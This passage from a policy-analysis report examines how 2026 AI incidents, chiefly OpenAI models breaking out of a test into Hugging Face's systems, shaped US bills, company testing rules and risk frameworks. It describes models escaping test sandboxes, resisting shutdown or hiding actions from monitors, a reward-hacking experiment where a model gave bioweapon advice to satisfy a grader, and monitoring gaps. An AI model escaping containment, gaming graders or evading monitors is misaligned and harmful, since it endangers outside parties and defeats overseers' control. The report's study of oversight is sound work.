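Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office, the sponsors called the danger "no longer theoretical" and presented the bill as a response to both the breach and the June shutdown. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) also linked the bill to the breach.

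However, the bill text that Lieu's office published has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure and at the start of the week in which Hugging Face first reported an attack. The 15-page bill must have taken some time to write, so the breach probably had little or no effect on its content. In the sponsors' press release, one supporter praised them for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

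The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI developers to be able to suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Developers would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and the Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown. A company that defied the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

Much of the federal bill had appeared in earlier legislation, which fits Kingdon's description of advocates with "solutions at hand." SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement in 2024. The federal bill also applies only to models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, the same figure as in SB 1047. The federal bill's $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline match SB 53. Moran had also introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June, apparently the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which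 LegiScan dates to June 25.

The bill's definition of a covered incident has four parts:

- an AI system interferes with a lawful order to shut it down
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disabling safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights, the numbers that make up the model

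None of these mentions hacking. The bill is mainly about loss of control, of which hacking is one possible result.

The bill may not cover the breach. Its definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that the test was no longer in a controlled environment once the models got out, but the bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming, not for "other structured testing". The research prototype may also fall outside the bill, which applies to technology that a company makes available to others, because OpenAI never intended to release it. If the sponsors had started writing the bill after July 21, they would probably have closed these gaps.

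The bill does little about biological misuse. The Secretary must consider biological, chemical and nuclear capabilities when updating the bill's definitions of covered companies and systems. If a chatbot helped someone make a pathogen, that might count as unintended conduct, but only after 10 people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. The bill also exempts organizations that offer their systems only for academic or noncommercial use, which would exclude many of the universities and nonprofits that build biological models. It contains nothing specific on AI-run research.

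### One senator's bills before and after

In September 2025, months before Mythos, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to have the government evaluate the most advanced AI systems. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the program would assess systems that might match or exceed human thinking in most areas and modify themselves to escape human control. The bill was anticipatory, but it went to a committee and the Senate never debated it on the floor.

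After the breach, Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. In a September 9 letter, he called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behavior, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). On October 1, he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack someone. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) mentions only hacking when describing the act.

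Hawley's older bill covered future systems in general, while the newer one addresses the kind of harm that had just occurred. This shift is the best evidence for the content claim among the federal bills of 2026. It is weaker evidence for the neglect claim, because Hawley didn't withdraw the first bill, which had made little progress even before the breach.

Hawley also held a hearing on September 30. He doubted that AI would wipe out humanity and was more worried about cyberattacks, but the witnesses spent much of their time on future risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, predicted that as companies have AI develop its own successors, there would be groups of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the group that attacked Hugging Face. He asked Congress to make companies disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they use for research into controlling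 AI. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety testing organization, warned that future models might hide their goals to avoid being shut down. He wanted outside researchers to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

The law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that the breach was "a concrete example of what many have long anticipated". Without the breach, these witnesses might have had no hearing at which to discuss AI-run research. Contrary to the neglect claim, an incident can therefore draw attention to warnings about other risks.

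### A Senate bill prompted by a warning

In early September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor the bill's main motivation was the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Coxon had warned that the race to develop self-improving models might lead to human extinction.

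No AI had caused such a disaster, so a bill based on Coxon's resignation would respond to a warning. It would also concern AI-run research, which the Kill Switch Act leaves out. Under McCubbins and Schwartz's theory, legislators have little reason to act for victims who don't exist yet, but three senators from both parties, including the Republican leader, reportedly did.

The claim rests on unnamed sources, however, and the resignation came seven weeks after the breach. Congress was already worried about AI, and OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national rules that same week. Nobody can say whether the resignation would have had any effect a year earlier. Lieu also cited the resignation as a reason to require kill switches, though his bill was already two months old.

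In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety and innovation. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their press release cites the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic, but also warns about "catastrophic misuse" and loss of control over advanced systems. A separate summary of the caucus's concerns focuses on how AI makes hacking easier and endangers infrastructure, personal data and banks.

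No federal AI safety bill had become law by early December. Bills that don't pass lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them.

| Federal measure | First appeared | Main event behind it | Reach beyond hacking | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | None in particular | Large: superintelligence, loss of control | In committee |
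| Executive order on frontier models | Draft in May, signed June 2 | Mythos (demonstration) | None in its testing rules | In force, testing voluntary |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | June 25 | Earlier than the breach | Depends on which incidents companies must report | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft of July 13, introduced July 23 | June shutdown and the breach | Large on loss of control, slight on biology, none on AI-run research | Not enacted |
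| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | September | Resignation (warning) | Probably large, given Coxon's warning | Not enacted |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | October 1 | The breach (harm) | Little or none | Not enacted |

A broader House proposal also came before the breach. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would limit state regulation of AI and set national rules for the most powerful systems, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*. The breach gave members with existing proposals a reason to promote them. Lieu, for example, told CNBC in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that the further hacks made his bill more urgent.

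In September, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which will have independent organizations assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Both had been before the legislature since 2025, so the incidents did not prompt the bills, though they may have helped them pass. Together the laws restore part of the outside checking that legislators had removed from SB 53, but neither requires a kill switch.

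At the end of September, the White House announced another executive order, this one on "super intelligence", and an agreement in which leading AI companies accepted voluntary testing. The companies' commitments are not legally binding. The government had not published the details of its earlier testing program. It had shared an outline with a few technology companies in August, and more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to release the rest.

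### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their tests

OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which ones could restart. On August 18 it announced broader measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the newest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

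The announcement cites the breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the framework had already committed OpenAI to pause development at the Critical level. If Astra was the real reason, the pause is a good example of an anticipatory rule working, because a test result triggered it before Astra had hurt anyone.

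But OpenAI made its decision about Astra on August 7, 17 days after it disclosed the breach, so the two causes are hard to separate. The company also had an interest in presenting the pause as part of a plan. Axios quotes an unnamed source as saying that the breach began a broader change in how AI companies thought about developing models safely.

Some individual measures are easier to trace. OpenAI redesigned its networks so that breaking into one service would no longer be enough to reach the internet, a change that closely matches what went wrong in July. By contrast, on August 7 it began monitoring all of Astra's tool use because of its decision about that model.

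In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning they can read. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. A model could therefore have up to an hour to do damage even if everyone follows the rules.

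The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company under pressure from competitors might prefer to monitor less, and OpenAI can change these rules because they are its own.

Anthropic had begun strengthening its security in early April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Also in April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic wrote, "What this work missed was evaluations". OpenAI had made a similar mistake by concentrating its monitoring on internal use of its models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

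Both companies were testing their models because they knew the models could hack, but they had not paid enough attention to the possibility that a test itself could harm outsiders. Anthropic explained that a test with only fictional targets can seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real. In threat-model terms, the companies had identified the right actor and roughly the right result but missed one of the steps. They learned of that step from the incidents, so the new safeguards were based partly on experience.

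Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23. By August 31 it had restarted both its own and its partners' tests, under new rules:

- Test environments should have no internet access by default, and staff should check this before each test.
- Staff should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, to find weaknesses.
- Every challenge should have a solution, because models that can't complete a task often look for another way.
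- The instructions should state which systems are off limits.
- A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model breaks the limits.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks "without a safe exit", so the two companies seem to have learned a similar lesson about impossible challenges.

Anthropic's investigation also went beyond hacking. Researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its environment and attacked other companies' systems. To satisfy an automated grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

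The experiment was artificial, because Anthropic normally tries to remove such environments and because another AI simulated the systems under attack. Still, it suggests that hacking during tests and helping with biological weapons can have a shared cause, like the careless developers in the earlier power-cut example. Research on the latest incident may therefore reduce a different future risk if the company looks for causes as well as fixing the fault.

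Critics doubt that companies should decide for themselves when they have done enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* notes that Anthropic reviewed its own incidents and chose when to restart outside tests, though the company also plans an independent review by METR. A follow-up House letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, says Anthropic did not fully answer whether anyone had warned it about such an incident. If someone had, Anthropic would have failed to act on a warning rather than failed to foresee the risk.

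### Is existing law enough?

At a House hearing on December 2, some members of Congress questioned whether the incidents called for new laws. "We have laws against unauthorized access to computer systems," said Representative Eric Burlison, who wanted to know where those laws fell short before Congress wrote more. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* also quotes Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who considers the agency's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices its main tool for policing AI developers' security.

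Regulators were already using existing powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The EU's AI Act was ready in time because the Commission's power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, a date legislators had set two years earlier. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, so it may have the same gap as the Kill Switch Act.

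The case for relying on existing law is strongest when a person uses AI to attack someone, because the crime is the same with or without AI. Trump's June order directs prosecutors to prioritize these cases. But the main federal hacking law generally covers only intentional access to a computer. OpenAI's staff did not choose Hugging Face as a target, and prosecutors can't charge a model. Ohm told the Senate hearing that the breach exposed gaps in the law, and proposed letting people sue developers whose agents carry out cyberattacks.

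Existing law also does more to punish harm than to prevent it. No federal law requires a company to isolate its tests or have outsiders check them. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told the House hearing that mandatory testing, incident reports and independent evaluations would be the easiest way to improve safety and accountability. Even Chilson accepted that the FTC might need to define a duty to reduce grave risks if current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophe.

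Another witness, Nicholas Leiserson, pointed to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022 but the government had still not put into effect. In his question, Burlison assumed that agencies were enforcing the laws they have. A second reporting law would not help much if it also took more than four years to take effect.

### How much one year can settle

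The best evidence from 2026 is the date on the Kill Switch Act's draft. This is only one bill, but the date counts against a strong version of the content claim. The timing of the bill's introduction is less clear evidence, because the House usually leaves for its summer recess in late July and sponsors with a finished bill had a reason to introduce it that week anyway.

Mythos led to an executive order while the breach led to no federal law, but this doesn't show that demonstrations move the US government more than incidents do. A president can sign an order alone, while a law must pass both houses of Congress. If Trump had needed Congress in June, Mythos might not have led to a rule either.

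The breach killed nobody and was hard for most people to picture, so the responses to it provide little evidence of what Congress would do after an AI-assisted attack that shut down hospitals. The breach also overlapped with other events, including the companies' later disclosures, Coxon's resignation and an election campaign in which AI was an issue.

The events of 2026 provide little evidence that the cyber incidents worsened the neglect of biological risks. Most of the new federal attention went to hacking and loss of control rather than biological misuse, but the gap in biological rules existed before Mythos. To show such an effect, researchers would have to find proposals on biological risks that lost staff, hearings or votes after July 2026.

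The next Congress could provide a better test of whether incidents shape the content of rules. If Lieu and Moran reintroduce the Kill Switch Act, researchers can compare drafts from before and after the breach, as with New York's chatbot bill. A new version that covers failures during testing but still includes little about biology would suggest that the breach had shaped its content.

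## How company risk frameworks have been revised

AI companies have revised their rules several times, so researchers can compare the versions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all replaced the risk frameworks they first published in 2023 or 2024. Anthropic also keeps a changelog that lists what it changed in each version and usually explains why.

Companies write these frameworks for harm that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic (2026) describes its own as an attempt to address risks "that are not present at the time the policy is written". If incidents shape the content of even these documents, they probably shape most rules. The companies' explanations for their revisions call for some caution, because a company that wants to escape a burdensome promise can call the change a clarification. The effect of a change therefore matters as much as the stated reason.

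### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 was for models that could, for instance, help someone make a dangerous weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. It also promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the policy's versions by the research organization GovAI.

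Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which triggers more testing but not automatically stronger safeguards. It explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threat was, but had since decided that this ability, at the level it first chose, didn't call for ASL-3. In the same revision it added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI research, because such systems might improve faster than anyone could test them. Both thresholds were guesses about future risks, and Anthropic mentioned no incident in either case.

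That revision also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step, so the model may have looked weaker than it was. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the short deadline had made its teams test often instead of testing well, but it was also relaxing a deadline it had missed.

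In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. The policy had already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and it now also excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of talking a model out of its safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect later that month, so it relaxed the standard just before having to meet it.

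The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Version 2.2* (2025) had been a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promised to meet the industry-wide standards alone.

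Anthropic gave three reasons for its largest retreat. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did little to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and no single company could meet the strictest standards. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for, so it justified even this retreat by a future problem rather than a past one.

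In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator thezvi objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but outsiders can rely much less on a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome.

The rewrite also added duties for Anthropic, which must now publish safety goals, grade its own progress, and, every three to six months, publish a report on the risks from its models. Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July 2026.

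### Reasons for Anthropic's changes

A company might revise a framework because of an incident, a new capability, practical experience, an unclear definition, competition or a legal duty. Anthropic also made some changes only because its view of a future threat had changed. The table puts those changes in a separate category and leaves out minor clarifications.

| Version | Change | Effect | Stated reason |
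|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Thresholds depend on specific capabilities, not broad classes of model | Neither | Definition |
| 2.0 | Self-replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | Looser | New view of threat |
| 2.0 | AI research threshold added | Stricter | New view of threat |
| 2.0 | Company must argue that a model is safe, instead of running preset tests | Neither | Experience |
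| 2.0 | Six months between full assessments instead of three | Looser | Experience |
| 2.0 | General requirements replace detailed test methods | Looser | Experience |
| 2.0 | ASL-2 security no longer covers attempts to copy a model through its answers | Looser | New view of threat |
| 2.0 | Different safeguards for internal and trusted users | Looser | None specific |
| 2.0 | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with outside advice | Stricter | Better oversight |
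| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold added for help to states' weapons programs | Stricter | Definition |
| 2.1 | AI research threshold split in two | Neither | Definition |
| 2.1 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Experience |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Looser | New view of threat |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to meet industry-wide standards alone | Looser | Competition |
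| 3.0 | Arguments for safety replace lists of future safeguards | Neither | Experience |
| 3.0 | Public safety goals and regular risk reports | Stricter | Experience |
| 3.0 | Nuclear and radiological weapons no longer in the thresholds | Looser | None specific |
| 3.0 | Threshold on misaligned AI replaces one on entry-level research | Neither | None specific |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded | Neither | Definition |
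| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust that helps oversee the company can request outside reviews | Stricter | None specific |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons reworded | Looser | Definition |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold excludes steady or slowing progress | Looser | Definition |
| 3.4 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 staff, not all regular staff | Looser | Experience |
| 3.4 | Risk reports may stop 30 days before publication | Looser | Experience |
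| 3.4 | Company must disclose that it has removed material | Stricter | None specific |

None of these 25 changes has a public incident as its stated reason. The stated reason is practical experience for eight, definitions for six, a new view of a threat for four and competition for one. The other six either have no specific reason or aim at better oversight. Legal duty doesn't appear among the reasons, possibly because Anthropic responds to laws in separate documents. Thirteen of the changes loosened the policy and six tightened it. These counts don't measure how important each change was, and people could reasonably classify several of them differently.

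The timing of the revisions doesn't closely follow incidents either. Anthropic revised the policy three times in its first 29 months, then published five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Progress in its models seems to explain the faster pace better than incidents do. Two weeks before the February rewrite, the company had said it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached the entry-level research threshold.

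Version 3.4 took effect 13 days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so this changelog can't show how Anthropic changed its framework in response to that summer's incidents. The new testing rules that Anthropic announced in August were a separate measure.

Incidents have more influence on Anthropic's Usage Policy, which tells customers what they may not do with Claude, than on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which they seem to have hardly affected. The company revises the Usage Policy every year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) draws on misuse the company saw over the previous year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. For example, state media outlets and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites, so Anthropic gathered its scattered rules on such campaigns into one section. The policy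 seems mostly to respond to past misuse, but it isn't purely reactive, since the update also adds controls for AI that takes physical actions on its own.

### No threshold for cyberattacks

Anthropic had clear opportunities to add a cyberattack threshold to its policy before July 2026 but did not. The 2024 and 2025 versions listed cyber operations only as a capability that needed further investigation. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-linked attacker had used Claude for hacking. It completely rewrote the policy three months later, then revised it three more times between announcing Mythos Preview in April and July, without adding a cyberattack threshold. Version 3.4 has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

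This is hard to reconcile with the content claim, since a well-publicized incident involving the company's own model left the list of risks unchanged. The policy's definition of catastrophe may explain why. It covers harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, and Anthropic may think a cyberattack is unlikely to be that severe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, thezvi understands this argument but still finds it odd to exclude cyber risks. This criticism is the reverse of the neglect claim, because it faults the framework for concentrating on the worst future disasters and leaving out a serious harm that is already occurring.

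Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it raised the rating because it was less certain, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Senior staff had disagreed about the decision.

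A cyberattack threshold might not have prevented the break-ins during testing. OpenAI had tracked the risk of cyberattacks since 2023 and Google DeepMind since 2024, yet both companies' models also broke into outside organizations during tests. A company can use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but it still has to apply them everywhere.

Anthropic's policy had covered biological weapons from the start, and in May 2025 the company introduced filters to stop its models from helping with them. The Next Web reports that, until April 2026, the filters didn't work on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested the models. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and it flagged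 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 that didn't, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did no harm, but it had not considered these platforms in its February risk report. The company had anticipated the threat but left one route to it open, much as it did with its cyber tests.

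### Persuasion at OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI would rate each model from low to critical on each risk, and could release a model only if it rated medium or lower on all four with its safeguards on. The company also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophe nobody had yet identified.

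In April 2025, OpenAI set five criteria for deciding which risks to track:

- **Plausible:** there is a believable way for advanced AI to cause the harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools that existed in 2021.
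- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can stop it once it is under way.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's list of risks, while keeping or adding biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

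Ten days later, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas, then withdrew it within a week. In August, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. These harms differ from the mass political persuasion that people had mostly worried about in 2023, but they also come from a model's influence over the person talking to it. OpenAI had removed the framework category closest to these harms just before such influence became a public scandal.

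OpenAI responded mostly outside its risk framework. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model, but it did not return persuasion to the list of tracked risks. In May 2026 it included harmful manipulation in a framework it published to meet its legal duties. The EU's Code of Practice already listed that risk, so the law is a more likely reason for its return than any one incident.

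OpenAI's 2025 version also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall level of risk has changed, then announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic made a broader version of this argument ten months later.

In August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised to rewrite the framework. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Among the three companies, the promised rewrite is the best candidate for a revision prompted by an incident. But Astra's hacking abilities could also explain it, as they could the company's pause in training that summer.

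### Manipulation at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework began in May 2024 with thresholds for self-replicating AI, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, DeepMind added a manipulation threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

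DeepMind said the threshold built on its own research into how AI manipulates people. The EU had published its Code of Practice two months earlier, so the law may also have influenced the decision. Incidents can't easily explain why one company dropped the subject while the other adopted it, because both had seen much the same news.

The company also expanded its treatment of misalignment. In February 2025 it added an approach to deceptive AI, based on whether a model can reason well enough to undermine human control unnoticed. In September it addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal uses of models that can greatly speed up AI research, on the grounds that such models can be dangerous before release. The breakouts of 2026 gave some support to this concern.

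| Framework and date | Change | Effect | Stated or likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five criteria for tracking a risk | Neither | Definition |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion removed | Looser | New view of threat |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Research list for risks that don't yet meet the criteria | Stricter | New view of threat |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards may weaken if a competitor's do | Looser | Competition |
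| OpenAI, May 2026 | Harmful manipulation in the legal framework | Stricter | Legal duty |
| DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security level for each threshold | Stricter | Experience |
| DeepMind, February 2025 | Approach to deceptive AI | Stricter | New view of threat |
| DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation threshold | Stricter | New view of threat |
| DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety reviews for large internal uses | Stricter | New view of threat |

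### Does measurement favor known threats?

OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable might exclude the risks that most need foresight. Experts can write a test for a danger when they already know the steps involved. For biological weapons, for example, they can ask a model to correct a faulty laboratory procedure and compare its answer with the right one. But nobody knows how to test a single model for a disaster caused by thousands of companies' AI agents reacting to each other. Even if both dangers were equally likely to cause a catastrophe next year, only the one with a test would get onto OpenAI's list.

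OpenAI responds to this objection with a list of research risks that don't yet meet all five criteria, including models that deliberately underperform on tests and models that undermine their own safeguards. The company says it will study these risks until it can track them. The "net new" criterion also counters a bias toward familiar harms by excluding disasters that people could already have caused without advanced AI. The objection is still partly right, because a risk on the research list doesn't automatically require safeguards, and a threat that remains hard to measure could stay there indefinitely.

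The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable seems a more serious obstacle to including persuasion than measurability. OpenAI had been publishing persuasion scores and had rated several models "medium", so measurability probably doesn't explain the removal. A model might do great damage by gradually making millions of people more dependent or more extreme. Gradual harms rarely become focusing events, and the requirement may keep them out of risk frameworks too.

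Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in including threats it can't measure well. In 2024 it stopped relying on preset tests, partly because they might miss emerging risks, and it now has a threshold for misaligned AI that depends on judgment rather than a score. It has found that even familiar dangers can become hard to measure. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

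The same thing has happened with AI research, where Anthropic said in its August 2026 report, quoted by Axios, that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A rule requiring good tests for every listed threat would keep new threats off the list, and it could also make a company drop an old threat just when models had become too capable for the tests.

### Do thresholds move when models approach them?

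A threshold that depends on judgment is easier to reinterpret than one that depends on a score. Critics suspect companies of reinterpreting thresholds when a model gets close to them, and the best evidence for this is Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic changed it from AI that could "significantly help" the people making these weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic said its models did not meet the new threshold but might give significant help to relevant groups, which would have made it hard to deny that they met the old one.

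Anthropic replies that the new wording describes the danger better. It thinks the main obstacle to making a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 is a shortage of world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. A model removes that obstacle if it replaces the specialist, but not if it only saves a weapons team some time. thezvi accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that route. Anthropic was at least open about the change, which its *Risk Report* (2026) covers in a section near the beginning.

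The AI research threshold has changed even more often. Anthropic created it in 2024, split it in two in 2025, and rewrote it three times in 2026. A company now reaches it if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubles in speed and AI itself is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the speed of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training triples, and so does the efficiency of the methods. Together, these gains are equivalent to 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

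The July revision addresses cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. For example, a chip shortage might cut the normal ninefold gain to threefold, and AI tools might restore it to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the speed of progress, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. But progress would be no faster than in a normal year, so Anthropic would not count this as reaching the threshold. It wants to detect the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may simply stay steady. Critics could answer that AI would already be doing a great deal of the research, and that the company would have little time to prepare if the chip shortage ended suddenly.

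Companies can have honest reasons to revise a threshold often as models approach it. The exact meaning doesn't matter while models are far below the threshold, so companies tend to discover ambiguities only when a model gets close. But honest revisions should sometimes make a threshold stricter. The table above lists nine changes to Anthropic's capability thresholds, not counting the general reorganization of 2024. Four loosened them, two tightened them and three did neither. Both of the stricter changes came before 2026. Since the start of 2026, three changes have loosened a threshold and none has tightened one. If honest revisions were equally likely to loosen or tighten a threshold, three in a row would all loosen it one time in eight, so the pattern is some evidence of bad faith but far from conclusive.

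In other cases, companies didn't move the threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in 2025 without being sure that its model required it. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold for requiring one. OpenAI left its "Critical" threshold for hacking unchanged when Astra seemed to be approaching it, and paused some training.

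thezvi expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. This fits the record fairly well. He allows that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants them to honor a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because the purpose of an advance commitment is to bind people who will later have reasons to make an exception.

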